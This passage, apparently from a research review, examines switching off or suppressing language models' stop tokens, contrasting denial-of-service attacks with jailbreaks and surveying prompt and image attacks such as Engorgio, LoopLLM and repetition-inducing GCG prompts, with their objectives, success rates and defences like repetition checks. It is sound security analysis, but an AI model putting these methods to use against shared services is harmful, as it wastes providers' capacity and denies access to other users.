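with $S_0=1$. Suppose the limit is 1,000 tokens and the stop probability is the same at every step. Cutting it from 1% to 0.01% raises the average response from 100 tokens to about 952, and cutting it further can add only another 48. The attacker's gain is a matter of degree.

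A jailbreak either works or fails on a given try, and an attacker who wants only one harmful answer can ignore 49 refusals if the fiftieth try works. An attacker who wants to waste computing time benefits from every response, so the effect grows in proportion to the number of requests. For example, 50 responses averaging 952 tokens total 47,600 tokens. A provider can therefore cap the damage by limiting both response length and the number of requests. Limiting requests also makes a jailbreak less likely, but one success may still be enough for the attacker.

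Adversarial decoding and jailbreaks also have different victims. NIST defines an availability attack by its effect on other users or processes, which can no longer get timely and consistent access to the system. *ThinkTrap* similarly describes how long responses use up a provider's computing capacity and leave less for legitimate users. The attacker doesn't need to read the output. In a jailbreak, the service can work normally for everyone else, and the danger depends on what someone later does with the answer.

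Security specialists have traditionally sorted attacks by whether they violate integrity, availability or privacy. Gu and colleagues describe integrity attacks as attempts to change a model's output and availability attacks as attempts to make the model less usable. By these definitions, a jailbreak would most naturally be an integrity attack. Vassilev and colleagues put it in a new category, misuse enablement, which covers attempts to get around the owner's restrictions on how a system is used. They limit integrity violations to attacks that make a system perform its intended task badly and serve the attacker's purpose instead. The new category suits jailbreaks better because the person asking gets the answer they asked for.

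Endless output can still damage integrity. If a program expects a one-word answer and receives that word followed by 10,000 others, it may fail or act on the wrong part. But this damage is a side effect that an attack on availability doesn't need in order to succeed. According to Gu and colleagues, some latency attacks leave the final answer unchanged, often deliberately, so a monitor that checks only accuracy will miss them.

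### Why refusal training does not help

Refusal training teaches a model to recognise and decline harmful requests. An attack that suppresses the stop token can use a harmless question that the model should answer, such as what the capital of France is. The model answers correctly but then keeps writing.

Even a refusal has to end with a stop token. If that token is banned, a model that declines a dangerous request has passed the safety test but must still keep writing. Training the model to stop sooner would not help, because the ban overrides any probability it gives to stopping. When an attacker can reach the decoder, the remedy has to be somewhere the attacker cannot change, such as a limit set on the server.

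Training can do more if the attacker controls only the prompt. A developer could teach a model to decline an open request for endless text or to give a short sample instead, and could also train it on prompts known to cause very long answers. But this works only if the model recognises the prompt as a problem, which is harder when the prompt looks innocent. Gu and colleagues note that a well-formed request of ordinary size can cause a disproportionate amount of computation, so it often gets past filters that flag large or frequent requests. Content filters have similar trouble, since a very long essay about Paris contains nothing forbidden.

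Defences against endless output also offer little protection against jailbreaks. Geiping and colleagues remark that a stricter token limit would have contained their denial-of-service attack, but the same limit would do little to stop a model from giving dangerous instructions that fit into 300 tokens. A provider needs both kinds of protection, because a model that resists every jailbreak could still be easy to make write without end.

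### Where the distinction blurs

A single change to the decoder can serve both goals. Dam, Knochelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Derailing Non-Answers via Logit Suppression at Output Subspace Boundaries*, found that suppressing certain tokens, including a stop token, made some reasoning models refuse sensitive questions less often. Most of the effect came from a different token, and the stop token's contribution was uneven. So to tell which kind of attack someone has made by suppressing a token, we need to know what they wanted and what the model produced.

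Common ways of scoring attacks can also confuse the two. Wei and colleagues used a word search that counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. In the denial-of-service test by Geiping and colleagues, the model's replies degenerated into endless gibberish. If a reply like that followed a harmful request and contained no refusal phrase, the word search would count it as a jailbreak, even though nobody could learn anything from it. Conversely, if a model refused and then rambled on to the token limit, the search would count the attack as a failure, even if the attacker's goal was to waste computing time.

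Language models used as judges have related problems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that measured jailbreak rates fall as the target model's answers get longer, and they suggest that the judge's error rate may vary with length. Huang and colleagues had to filter out answers that their judge wrongly marked as harmful, though they contained only a stop token or a marker for unknown text. An experiment that bans the stop token and measures the change in harmful content should therefore compare answers of equal length, because otherwise the change may partly come from the judge's errors.

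### Whether changing one's own decoder is an attack

A person who downloads an open-weight model and bans its stop token has not broken into anything. The software offers the setting, the person owns or rents the computer, and no other users are waiting for it to answer. Whether to call this an attack is partly a matter of definition, but it affects who should address it.

Safety researchers often call changes to one's own decoder an attack, at least when the aim is harmful content. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* groups changes to decoding settings with optimised prompts as attacks on a model in use, and Wei and colleagues describe altered decoding as a malicious setting. This makes practical sense because a developer cannot control how people run a model once it has released the model's parameters. If the model refuses dangerous requests only at the recommended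 temperature, those refusals offer little protection, and testing the worst settings reveals that. The output can also be used to hurt other people, even when the person running the model owns the computer.

NIST's definition of availability supports the opposite view, that suppressing the stop token on a private machine is not a denial-of-service attack, though few people have argued this explicitly. Under that definition, an attack on availability interferes with access by other users or processes. If the only user is the person who banned the token, the process mainly uses that person's own time and electricity, and they can end it whenever they like.

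People also suppress the stop token for ordinary purposes, with no adversary or victim. *Perpetual Text Generation Using Dynamic Temperature Adjustment* (2025), a blog post, describes an attempt to get longer continuous text out of a model. It reports that the model's uncertainty fell and the probability of the stop token rose shortly before the text ended. The first remedy tried was to suppress the stop token. Setting a minimum length in vLLM does much the same thing for part of a response.

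Part of the disagreement is about who owns the restriction. NIST defines misuse as getting around limits that the system's owner has imposed. Someone who runs a downloaded model could claim to own that system and be free to remove its limits. But Vassilev and colleagues also count retraining a model to remove its refusals as an attack, even when its parameters are openly available. On their account, removing the limits from one's own copy can still be an attack when the result is harmful content.

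Another objection is that decoding settings add little to what someone with the model's parameters can already do. Wei and colleagues found that removing about 3% of Llama 2's parameters raised the success rate of harmful requests from zero to over 90% while leaving the model's general abilities mostly intact, so a person with some skill can get around refusals without changing the decoder. But changing a setting is much easier, so many more people can do it.

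Whether it is reasonable to call a change to the decoder an attack depends on its purpose and on who it affects. Changing a decoder to obtain dangerous instructions is reasonably called an attack even on a private machine, because the instructions can be used to hurt other people. Banning the stop token to see what the model writes is an experiment if the person doing it pays for the computing, but an attack if someone else has to pay or wait without having agreed to it. A student who runs the experiment on a laptop harms nobody, but running it on a university's shared server could delay other people's work. A customer who bans the token through a company's API pays for the extra tokens, and whether other users notice depends on how much spare capacity the company has and how it divides that capacity between them.

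## What happens when the stop token is switched off

Anyone who controls the decoder can keep a model writing without changing the model or the prompt. They can ban the stop token so the model never produces it, or they can let the model produce it and have the software continue generating anyway. The two methods result in different text, and developers use both for ordinary purposes.

### The arithmetic of a ban

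Suppose a model has just answered "Paris." and the stop token has a probability of 0.90, a line break 0.06, the word "It" 0.03, and all other tokens together 0.01. The software bans the stop token by setting that token's logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The remaining probabilities must add up to one, so each grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.90), or ten.

A logit bias is more gradual. Adding a number *b* to the stop token's logit multiplies its odds by $e^b$. If *p* is the old probability and $p'$ the new one,

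$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{b}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In this example the odds of stopping start at 9 to 1. A bias of -5 multiplies them by about 0.0067, which leaves odds of 0.061 and a probability of about 5.7%. A bias of -100 multiplies them by about $4 \times 10^{-44}$.

| Next token | No change | Bias of -5 | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop token | 0.90 | 0.057 | 0 |
| Line break | 0.06 | 0.566 | 0.60 |
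| "It" | 0.03 | 0.283 | 0.30 |
| All others | 0.01 | 0.094 | 0.10 |

OpenAI's *Create completion*, a reference page for one of its programming interfaces, describes a bias of -100 as a ban on a token, while an OpenAI help page describes it as strongly discouraging the token. The help page is right in principle, because the probability never quite reaches zero, but it is so small that the stop token will never appear in practice.

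The effect of a small bias depends on how likely the model already was to stop. If the stop probability was 99.9%, a bias of -5 still leaves an 87% chance of stopping. If it was 90%, the same bias reduces the chance to 5.7%, and a text could continue past ten such points in a row more than half the time.

Banning the stop token doesn't change the relative probabilities of the other tokens. If a line break was twice as likely as "It" before the ban, it is still twice as likely afterward. But the ban can make very unlikely tokens likely. If the stop token had a probability of 0.9999, the other tokens would have a total probability of 0.0001, and the ban would multiply each of their probabilities by 10,000. A token with one chance in 20,000 would then come up half the time. So the clearer it is that a text should end, the more the continuation depends on tokens that the model rated as nearly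 impossible, and training does little to improve how the model ranks those tokens.

Some models have more than one stop token (Forgather lists two for Qwen 3's chat models), and banning only one may achieve little. Suppose the 0.90 in the example consists of 0.88 for an end-of-turn token and 0.02 for an end-of-text token. Banning only the first raises the second to about 0.17, and the response may well end there.

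Ordinary words are harder to ban than stop tokens because, according to the help page, a word can still appear with different capitalisation or as a sequence of smaller tokens. A model with its stop token switched off can still write "The End", but those words don't make the software stop generating text.

### Banning the token and ignoring it

When the software ignores a stop token instead of banning it, the token goes into the text and the model continues from there. The continuation depends on what usually came after that token in training.

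*Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (Bavarian, Jun and colleagues, 2022) explains that developers typically join training documents end to end, with an end-of-text token at each boundary. The training data therefore contains many examples in which one text ends and an unrelated one begins. OpenAI's older interface relies on this when a customer sends no prompt. The software supplies the end-of-text token instead, and the model writes as if starting a new document. Ignoring an end-of-text token in the middle of a response should have much the same effect.

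When the end-of-turn token is switched off, a model usually writes another turn instead of stopping. Techinix's Llama 3 model wrote 19 more turns after its first answer and kept saying goodbye. It labelled all of these turns as the assistant's, but they read like two people talking. Near the end, it wished somebody a great day and then answered the wish. According to Techinix, the base version of the model, which had no chat training, didn't do this.

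Other models go on to write the user's next message. Developers don't usually train chat models to do this, and *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) proposes it as a test of what a model has learned about conversations. The model is given a question, an answer and the label that introduces a user's message, and it writes the message. The message counts as grounded if it responds to the answer, and as degenerate if it isn't a plausible next message. An invented user message can look sensible, which makes it a nuisance for software that treats every word of a response as the assistant's.

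When the stop token is banned, the model cannot end its turn and has to keep writing after it finishes its reply. Its training data contains few examples of what to write next, because a stop token nearly always follows a finished reply.

Programs don't use "ignore" and "ban" consistently. One widely used open-source program has a setting whose name refers to ignoring the stop token, but the setting bans every end token by giving it a logit of minus infinity. Anyone comparing results from two programs needs to check which operation each one performs.

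### Why developers switch it off

OpenAI's reference page uses a ban on the end-of-text token as its example of logit bias. The example has no hostile purpose. The interface it describes stops after 16 tokens unless the customer raises the limit, so a customer who only bans the token gets 16 tokens and a note that the response ended because of its length.

Engineers ignore stop tokens when they measure the speed of a system. If one machine's responses average 40 tokens and another's average 900, their speeds are hard to compare, so testers make every response the same length. SambaNova, which sells AI hardware and serving software, provides a setting for this that ignores the stop token. It is off by default, and an administrator has to enable it for each deployment. Requests that use it without permission behave as normal. SambaNova says the setting is not meant for customers' everyday traffic.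 In version 1.2 of the software, single requests ran stably. With three at once, outputs of 64,000 tokens or more led to failures, and with ten or more at once, every request failed at every output length. SambaNova restricts the setting because of these failures, which it expects to fix in version 2.0.

Researchers also suppress end tokens to make a model reason for longer, and they do it routinely with diffusion language models. These models start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over several passes, usually beginning with the positions they are most confident about. Training examples often end in a run of stop tokens, so these tokens are easy to predict. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a model that filled an entire block with stop tokens, one at a time from the last position to the first. The remedy was to set the end-of-sequence token's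 logit to minus infinity and leave a separate end-of-turn token to finish the answer.

Suppressing the stop token can improve a model's performance considerably. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) compares a diffusion model with and without suppression on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Suppression raised accuracy from 52.8% to 75.6% and cut the share of responses that gave only a bare answer from 90.8% to 3.2%.

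How long the suppression lasts matters a great deal. *Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026) tests four policies on a diffusion model:

- With no suppression, 20% of outputs had a stop token in the first 128 positions.
- The best policy let the model predict stop tokens but kept none of them until the final pass. The model then scored 70.5% on GSM8K and 46% on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs.
- Banning the token on every pass except the last left 22.9% of outputs with no ending, and the HumanEval score was only 14%.
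- Banning it on every pass left all outputs without an ending.

So delaying the stop token helped, while removing it from the model's predictions did harm even when the ban ended before the last pass.

*DSL-LLaDA* (2026) reports that banning the stop token in LLaDA, another diffusion model, replaced short outputs with massive repetition, but the repetition fell when the model had more passes to fill in the text. With a ban alone, the repetition score was 59% with 16 passes, 35% with 32, and under 1% with the most passes tested. Much of the repetition therefore came from filling in too many positions at once, and the ban exposed it by forcing the model to write text in those positions.

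Even when suppressing the stop token works, the user can no longer see whether the model would have stopped on its own, and a failure to stop can be a sign of poor text. Bavarian and colleagues trained models to fill a gap in the middle of a text and to produce an end token where the new passage joined the text after it. When a model failed to produce the token within a reasonable length, it was often having trouble making the join, and the passage tended to be worse.

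### Repeated endings and repeated answers

Few researchers have banned the stop token in an ordinary chat model and recorded what it wrote. No published experiment appears to have done this with a leading 2026 model on everyday questions and counted the kinds of text it produced. The nearest evidence comes from an informal test on an old model, a 2026 study of mathematics problems, and earlier research that used other methods to make models write past the point where they would normally stop.

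*Perpetual Text Generation Using Dynamic Temperature Adjustment*, a 2025 blog post, informally tested the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. With the stop token suppressed, the model wrote phrases such as "The End" and "Conclusion". This is to be expected, since the most likely alternatives to ending a text are often words that announce its end. The line break also competed with the stop token. In one example, the model predicted three line breaks before the stop token became the most likely token.

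More randomness got the model past these endings, but the text often lost touch with what came before. The most successful method deleted the last part of the text whenever the model would have stopped, doubled the temperature, and lowered it again as the model rewrote the passage. This added about 1,000 tokens and kept the text closer to the subject. The post shows individual examples and gives no counts, so we can't tell from it how often any of this happens.

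*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) gives counts, though for an unusual model. Sheikh trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same few hundred mathematics solutions about eight times each, and then on unrelated material. After the second stage, the model's reasoning was badly damaged, and the model often stopped after a few lines. To test whether stopping early was the whole problem, Sheikh applied a bias of -100 to the four tokens that could end the model's turn, until the model had closed its reasoning. Three of the four were versions of the word "User", because this model ended its turns by starting to write the user's next message.

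Banning the stop token had opposite effects on two versions of the model. The version trained on everyday instructions in the second stage improved in accuracy from 57.7% to 74.1%, and it finished its reasoning in 91% of answers, up from 26%. So at least some of the early stops had cut off useful work. The version trained on puzzles with bare answers in that stage fell in accuracy from 23.5% to 19.9%. It closed its reasoning in only 3% of samples and wrote until the token limit in 97%. It put its final answer in a box, as mathematics models usually do, but did so repeatedly, with a median of 180 boxed answers per sample.

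Many of those samples had first given a correct answer. Scored by the first boxed answer instead of the last, the version that couldn't stop got 57.5% of its samples right. It often wrote a wrong answer after a correct one because it couldn't end its turn. Sheikh added this scoring method after seeing the samples, and a damaged model working on mathematics is a poor guide to how often an undamaged chat model would do the same. Still, the result shows that a model that keeps writing can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, which matters for any program that reads only the last line.

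### Beyond the lengths seen in training

*The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) looks inside models that have to continue past their expected endings, which helps explain why their text gets worse as well as longer. The researchers trained small networks on short examples and tested them on longer ones. Some networks learned to predict a stop token, while others never saw one. During the test, the researchers set the stop token's probability to zero and cut the output at the correct length to judge the content separately from the decision to stop.

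One task turned written commands into a robot's movements. The networks trained on sequences of up to 22 movements and then had to produce longer ones. The table shows how often they got the whole sequence right:

| Network | Free to stop | Stop token banned | Never trained to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 16% | 18% | 61% |
| Transformer | 0% | 53% | 58% |

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, had mainly been stopping too soon. With its stop token suppressed, it did almost as well as the network that had never learned to stop. The LSTM hardly improved, because most of what it wrote past its expected ending was wrong. It tended to repeat the last movement or add unrelated ones. But when the training examples had up to 24 movements, suppressing the token raised the LSTM's score from 8% to 46%, so the first comparison understates how much suppression can help.

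Newman and colleagues traced the LSTM's failures to its hidden state, the numbers the network carries from one step to the next. Once the stop token became the most likely prediction, the hidden state stayed in a region associated with stopping, which they called a length attractor, even though the decoder was picking other tokens. The networks trained without a stop token had no such region and kept moving between states. This is a plausible explanation for why a model gets stuck after its answer, but the plots showing it captured less than a third of the variation in the hidden states.

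The pattern was less clear in human language. In translation from German to English, banning the stop token improved the translations of long sentences, but networks trained without a stop token had no consistent advantage over those trained with one. Newman and colleagues suggest that ordinary sentences contain many other clues to length. In their tests, a robot command or a German sentence still had content left to produce, so a ban could keep the output from ending too soon. In the Paris example, the answer "Paris." is already complete, so the text that a ban forces the model to add has no purpose.

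Long training examples can also cause the opposite failure, in which a model writes too much. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captions, describes earlier research in which models trained on long captions kept going after they had covered everything relevant in the picture, partly because the stop token had become less likely.

### Invented facts, new topics and loops

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, studied what models write when they run out of learned facts. They left the stop token on and asked for more items than exist, for example by starting a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. Then they labelled each item as correct, invented or repeated.

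Small models in the Pythia family mostly repeated items, while larger ones repeated less and invented more. Models also shifted from repeating to inventing as they trained on more text, and usually when they were trained to follow instructions. When the lists concerned people who did not exist, invented answers rose from about 15% in models with fewer than one billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. Removing the number 25 from the requests didn't change the pattern. From smaller to larger Pythia models, repeated items fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list, and invented ones rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

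Within a single output, the order was reversed, and a model usually began with correct items, moved on to invented ones and ended by repeating itself. Ivgi and colleagues found this order in every combination of model and question set they tested, far too regularly to be chance. Models also shifted gradually toward repetition in ordinary prose, reusing words more and more as they wrote biographies. After about 150 tokens, only half the tokens from the weaker models were distinct, compared with typically 70% to 80% in Wikipedia articles of up to 512 tokens.

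Sampling at a higher temperature reduced repetition, but the model invented more facts and gave fewer correct ones. Readers can spot a loop at once but may miss a false item in a tidy list. So raising the temperature to keep the text readable after banning the stop token may produce text that looks better but is less reliable.

These results suggest roughly how text that can't end might develop. A strong model might restate its answer, add true details, then add false ones, and only later begin to rephrase itself and loop. A weak model would loop sooner. Greedy decoding may never leave the loop, as later researchers proved for some loops. But this is an inference. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and they lacked facts, whereas a model that has named the capital of France has already answered the question. How long a 2026 model would write sensibly with its stop token suppressed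 is still unknown.

Some models got out of a list by finishing an item or a biography and then starting a new one on a different subject. Llama 3 often did this when the prompt included examples of lists that ended with a change of topic. In those cases, the text continued but no longer answered any question.

The topic a model turns to may depend on its model family. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, collected 256,000 outputs from 16 models given only short inputs with no subject. OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly wrote about programming (27.1%) and mathematics (24.6%). Llama models turned to literature more than the others did, DeepSeek models often produced religious text, and Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice questions. Many outputs then broke down into repeated phrases, which also differed between families. The study did not suppress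 the stop token, but a model that is no longer following the conversation is in a similar position, so a sudden quiz or a page of code after the answer would be unsurprising.

### Memorised text

A model that has gone on too long occasionally writes out part of its training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It did so several hundred times, then began producing other text. Most of this was nonsense, but a small part was copied exactly from the web. For $200 in fees, the team extracted more than 10,000 different passages, including novels, computer code and personal details. The longest passage was over 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs examined, 16.9% contained memorised personal information.

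The divergence happened only with words that were a single token. In a related OpenAI model, the chance of repeating such a word again fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repetitions. With words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% for thousands of repetitions. Nasr and colleagues could not explain this difference, but they suspected that the model diverges because a long run of one token puts it into a state like the one after an end-of-text token, so that it disregards the conversation and starts a new document. They measured part of the internal state of LLaMA 7B, an open model, and it did move towards the state at the beginning of a text. This supports the theory only partially, because LLaMA 7B diverged without revealing any training data.

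If the theory is right, ignoring an end-of-text token should produce a similar reset more directly, since the model writes the boundary itself. The output would still be mostly new text. Nasr and colleagues also measured memorisation in models continuing a text, and found that between 0.03% and 0.85% of the tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the web. Ivgi and colleagues looked for memorised passages in their own outputs and found none. Endless output could therefore contain memorised text, which would be a serious privacy problem, but there is no good evidence that banning the stop token commonly causes this.

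### Reading the output as a confession or a plea

Text written past a natural ending can seem to reveal something that the model normally hides. The remarks about waiting from Techinix's model, for instance, can sound impatient. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Why White-Box Redteaming Makes Me Feel Weird*, describes more disturbing examples, but they come from experiments that did not suppress the stop token, so they are not evidence of what suppressing it produces. Its author had searched for prompts that force a model to write harmful text, altered a model's inputs directly, and retrained a model to remove its refusals. The garbled results included words such as "stop" and "please".

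Commenters objected that readers notice the pleas and overlook the meaningless fragments around them, and that the inputs were so far from normal use that the words might not mean what they would mean from a person. One suggested that the models were imitating stories about mind control. The author replied that any readable output can be traced to training data, and that it would still be interesting if a model treated a strange input as coercion without being told it was. Both points can be true without settling whether a model can suffer. Banning the stop token calls for the same caution, because it makes the decoder choose among words that the model had rated as unlikely. A plea in one long output is weak evidence until someone reports how many other outputs contained something else, such as a recipe, a quiz or another goodbye.

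## Prompts and images that keep a model writing, 2024 to 2026

Most attackers cannot ban a stop token because the decoder runs on someone else's server, so they look for a prompt or an image that keeps the probability of stopping low throughout the response. Sponge examples and the attacks on machine translators had already lengthened output in this way. Chat models have higher token limits, so their output can run longer.

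If *x* is the input and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens that the model writes in reply, the general objective is

$$\min_x\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p^{\text{stop}}(x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

where $p^{\text{stop}}$ is the probability of stopping at step *i* and *N* is the number of output tokens that the attacker takes into account. Some methods use the stop token's logit instead of its probability. In either case the attacker chooses *x* once, before the model has written anything, whereas a ban in the decoder applies afresh at every step.

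Long outputs are hard to control because the model can stop at any token. If the stop probability is constant, a response has an even chance of getting past 100 tokens when that probability is about one in 145 per token. For an even chance of getting past 2,000 tokens, the probability must be about one in 2,900. In practice, the stop probability jumps wherever the text could reasonably end. If a response has ten such places and the attack cuts the chance of stopping at each from 95% to 20%, the model has an 80% chance of getting past any one of them but only an 11% chance of getting past all ten.

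Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LoopLLM* that attacks on the stop token weaken as the output grows because they only delay the ending, without fundamentally changing the structure of the text. *Chatter Attack* adds that the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length. With only two plausible tokens at each step, there are about a thousand replies of ten tokens and more than $10^{30}$ of 100 tokens. An attacker can tune a prompt against a few sampled replies, but one unexpected token can make the real reply diverge from all of them.

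### Aiming for repetition

Geiping and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty in 2024 by aiming at the start of the reply. They used GCG to find a 64-token prompt that made a small Llama 2 chat model likely to write a short greeting 24 times in a row. The average response grew from 128 tokens to 6,019, or 14,613 with greedy decoding. Without the attack, the longest of 50 responses had 178 tokens.

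They named suppressing the stop token as an alternative objective and found the repetition target the most effective, but they published no figures for the alternatives, so the size of its advantage is unknown. After some repetitions, the model left its usual chat format and wrote endless gibberish instead of the intended loop. A chat model learns to stop at the end of a recognisable reply, and gibberish probably contains few places that resemble such an ending.

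### Why some loops cannot end

Hammouri, Derya and Sunar (2025) proved in *Non-Halting Queries* that some loops are permanent. Their theorem concerns a model that reads only the most recent *w* tokens, its context window, and runs at temperature zero, so the same window always leads to the same next token. Suppose the model writes *b* tokens of introduction and then falls into a cycle of *c* tokens. If the cycle is still going when the output is $b+w+c$ tokens long, it will never end.

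After $b+w$ tokens, the prompt and the introduction have dropped out of the window, which now contains only the cycle. After another *c* tokens, the model has gone round the cycle once more, so the window is identical to the one it had *c* tokens earlier. The model must therefore choose the same next token as it did then, and the same is true of every later token. Because the cycle contains no stop token, the model never produces one.

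With a window of 8,000 tokens and a three-token cycle that begins after 20 tokens, an observer can be certain at token 8,023.

The theorem does not apply to the many services that end a response, and with it any loop, when the context window is full. The proof also assumes a decoder that makes no random choices. Decoding at temperature zero meets this condition, but nucleus sampling can also meet it. With a threshold of 0.9, nucleus sampling keeps a single token whenever that token's probability is above 0.9, so the decoder has no random choice to make if every token in the cycle exceeds the threshold.

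When the decoder samples from the full vocabulary, any loop can break, but it may take a very long time. In one experiment at a temperature of 1, Hammouri and colleagues saw loops begin in only about 40% of attempts. Those loops tended to persist, even when the researchers let the output run past 250,000 tokens. If the chance of leaving such a loop were one in 100,000 at each token, it would last 250,000 tokens only about 8% of the time.

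### Getting a chat model into a loop

Base models fall into loops easily, and the base version of Llama 3 did so after almost any short repeated input. Chat models usually answer or ignore a repetitive message, so Hammouri and colleagues wrote a prompt template that leads the model to produce the repetition itself. They tested it with 100 random words on five models at temperature zero. It caused loops with 97 of the words on both GPT-4o and a small Llama 3.1 model, 91 on a small Gemma 2 model, 44 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. On average, the successful prompts for Gemini contained more than 100 times as much repetition as those for GPT-4o.

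The GPT-4o result is partly an inference. OpenAI's interface cut each response off at 4,096 tokens, about 3% of the model's context window and far short of the length that the theorem requires. Each response was still looping at that point and ended with the reason "length". The loops might have continued indefinitely, but the cutoff prevented anyone from observing this.

The results of Hammouri and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that newer models resist these loops better. An experimental release of Gemini 1.5 Pro did not loop on a word that had worked on earlier versions. But GPT-4o was easier to make loop than an older GPT-4, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet looped at every temperature they tried, while two models from the previous Claude generation stopped looping above 0.6. An extra space or a slight rewording could also keep the template from working.

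Blocking one template would not remove the weakness, however. In another experiment, a program searched for three-token inputs that would make the small Llama 3.1 model write a randomly chosen token twice. Although the search targeted only those two tokens of output, 1,512 of the 10,000 inputs it produced led to endless loops.

### Delaying the stop token or starting a loop

The best-known prompt attack that directly targets the stop token is Engorgio, from *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2024). According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, an attacker with the model's parameters can use it to make outputs roughly 2 to 13 times longer, typically reaching more than 90% of the token limit. Finding one reusable prompt for a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model took about 165 seconds on a single high-end graphics processor. Prompts made for a base model also worked on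 versions that others had trained further, but made their outputs only 1.5 to 2.5 times longer.

LoopLLM leaves the stop token out of its objective. The attacker picks a short cycle of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_c$ and searches for a string to add to an ordinary request so that the following quantity is as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{cycle}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_{j=1}^{c}p_i(t_j)$$

Here $p_i(t_j)$ is the probability of token $t_j$ at position *i* of the output. The inner sum rewards any token from the cycle at any position, which is an easier target than a fixed sequence. Once the model has begun to repeat itself, each repetition makes the next more likely, as Holtzman and colleagues found with GPT-2. Li and colleagues confirmed that the repetition has to be in the output. A few repetitions in a chat model's reply quickly made the reply more predictable, but adding more repetition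 to the input did not. The attacker therefore has to control only the beginning of the output, because the repetition then continues by itself.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 12 open chat models with 100 ordinary requests. The table gives the average response length in tokens for five of these models. The LoopLLM column shows results for a cycle of one token. LLMEffiChecker is Feng and colleagues' method, which was developed from the attacks on translators.

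| Model | Token limit | No attack | Engorgio | LLMEffiChecker | LoopLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 8,192 | 298 | 461 | 1,497 | 7,439 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 353 | 396 | 1,486 | 3,892 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2,048 | 233 | 285 | 815 | 1,507 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 270 | 361 | 711 | 836 |
| StableLM 3B | 1,024 | 222 | 353 | 619 | 712 |

Simply asking for an endless answer achieved little. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the average from 353 tokens to 619.

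According to the paper's summary, LoopLLM reaches over 90% of the maximum length, compared with 20% for earlier methods. The 90% figure holds for eight of the 12 models, while the other four range from 70% to 83%. The 20% figure describes a success rate rather than length. It matches the share of LLMEffiChecker's prompts for which enough responses reached the limit to count as a success. Engorgio's share was between 1% and 10%.

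This looks like a flat contradiction of Engorgio's reported 90%, but the two tests probably presented their prompts differently. In their main test, Li and colleagues put each prompt inside the markers that normally surround a user's message. They suspected that Engorgio's original test had left these markers out and had the model continue the prompt as plain text. So they repeated the comparison without markers on two models, with a limit of 1,024 tokens:

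| Model | Ordinary requests | Engorgio | LoopLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4 9B | 624 | 893 | 1,024 |
| Llama 2 7B | 475 | 866 | 1,024 |

Engorgio now reached 87% and 85% of the limit, close to its original result. But ordinary requests also ran long, and 54% of those sent to GLM4 counted as reaching the limit. Much of the extra length came from the format, because without the markers the model has no clear turn to finish. Compared with ordinary requests in the same format, Engorgio added 43% on one model and 82% on the other.

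Both reports can be right. Engorgio works well on a model that continues raw text and poorly on one that answers inside a chat format, which is how people normally use chat models. The type of model doesn't explain the gap, because Engorgio's targets included chat-trained models such as Vicuna and Koala. Li and colleagues had an interest in making a rival method look weak, but *Chatter Attack* also reports modest results for Engorgio. On three newer models, it made answers 1.2 to 3.6 times longer, and the average answer stayed below a third of the length limit on all three. That paper promotes a rival method too, so a neutral comparison would still be useful.

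LoopLLM's success rates also need careful interpretation, because Li and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if at least three of its 16 sampled responses reached the limit. The average lengths are better evidence, and for most of the models they support the same conclusion.

### How each kind of attack gives itself away

Engorgio's prompts look like random words, so a filter that rejects improbable text would easily catch them before the model answers. Li and colleagues measured the prompts' perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, at 6,728, compared with 69 for ordinary requests. LoopLLM's single-token prompts scored only 42 because repetition is easy to predict, so the same filter would let them through.

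The loops are easier to spot in the output. When Li and colleagues added a rule that halts generation after one token has repeated too many times, the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 93% to 14%. With a five-token cycle, the success rate fell only from 79% to 76%. vLLM's optional check for repeated patterns, which Li and colleagues did not test, can look for patterns longer than one token, so it might catch that version too.

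Randomness can help a model enter a loop or leave one. On GLM4, the single-token attack succeeded with 68% of prompts under greedy decoding, 84% at a temperature of 0.6 and 61% at 1.2. A loop can become permanent under greedy decoding, but a greedy decoder won't enter it if the looping token is only the second most likely choice. With a little randomness, the model sometimes picks that token and starts the loop, but too much randomness makes it more likely to leave.

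### Images, video and sound

Verbose Images, a 2024 attack on models that answer questions about pictures, alters an image to make the stop token less likely, as the 2022 attack on captioning programs did. Gu and colleagues report that, across four models, it multiplied the average output length by 7.87 on one collection of photographs and 8.56 on another. Response times rose much less evenly, to about twice as long on one model and 24 times as long on another. The responses were also repetitive, so an attack that targets only the stop token can still produce something like a loop.

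VLMInferSlow works without the access to model parameters that Verbose Images needs, but it is much less effective, making outputs at best a little over twice as long. Other attacks in the survey combine images with prompts to get more than 10,000 tokens from one request, or trap a model in a loop that fills its context window.

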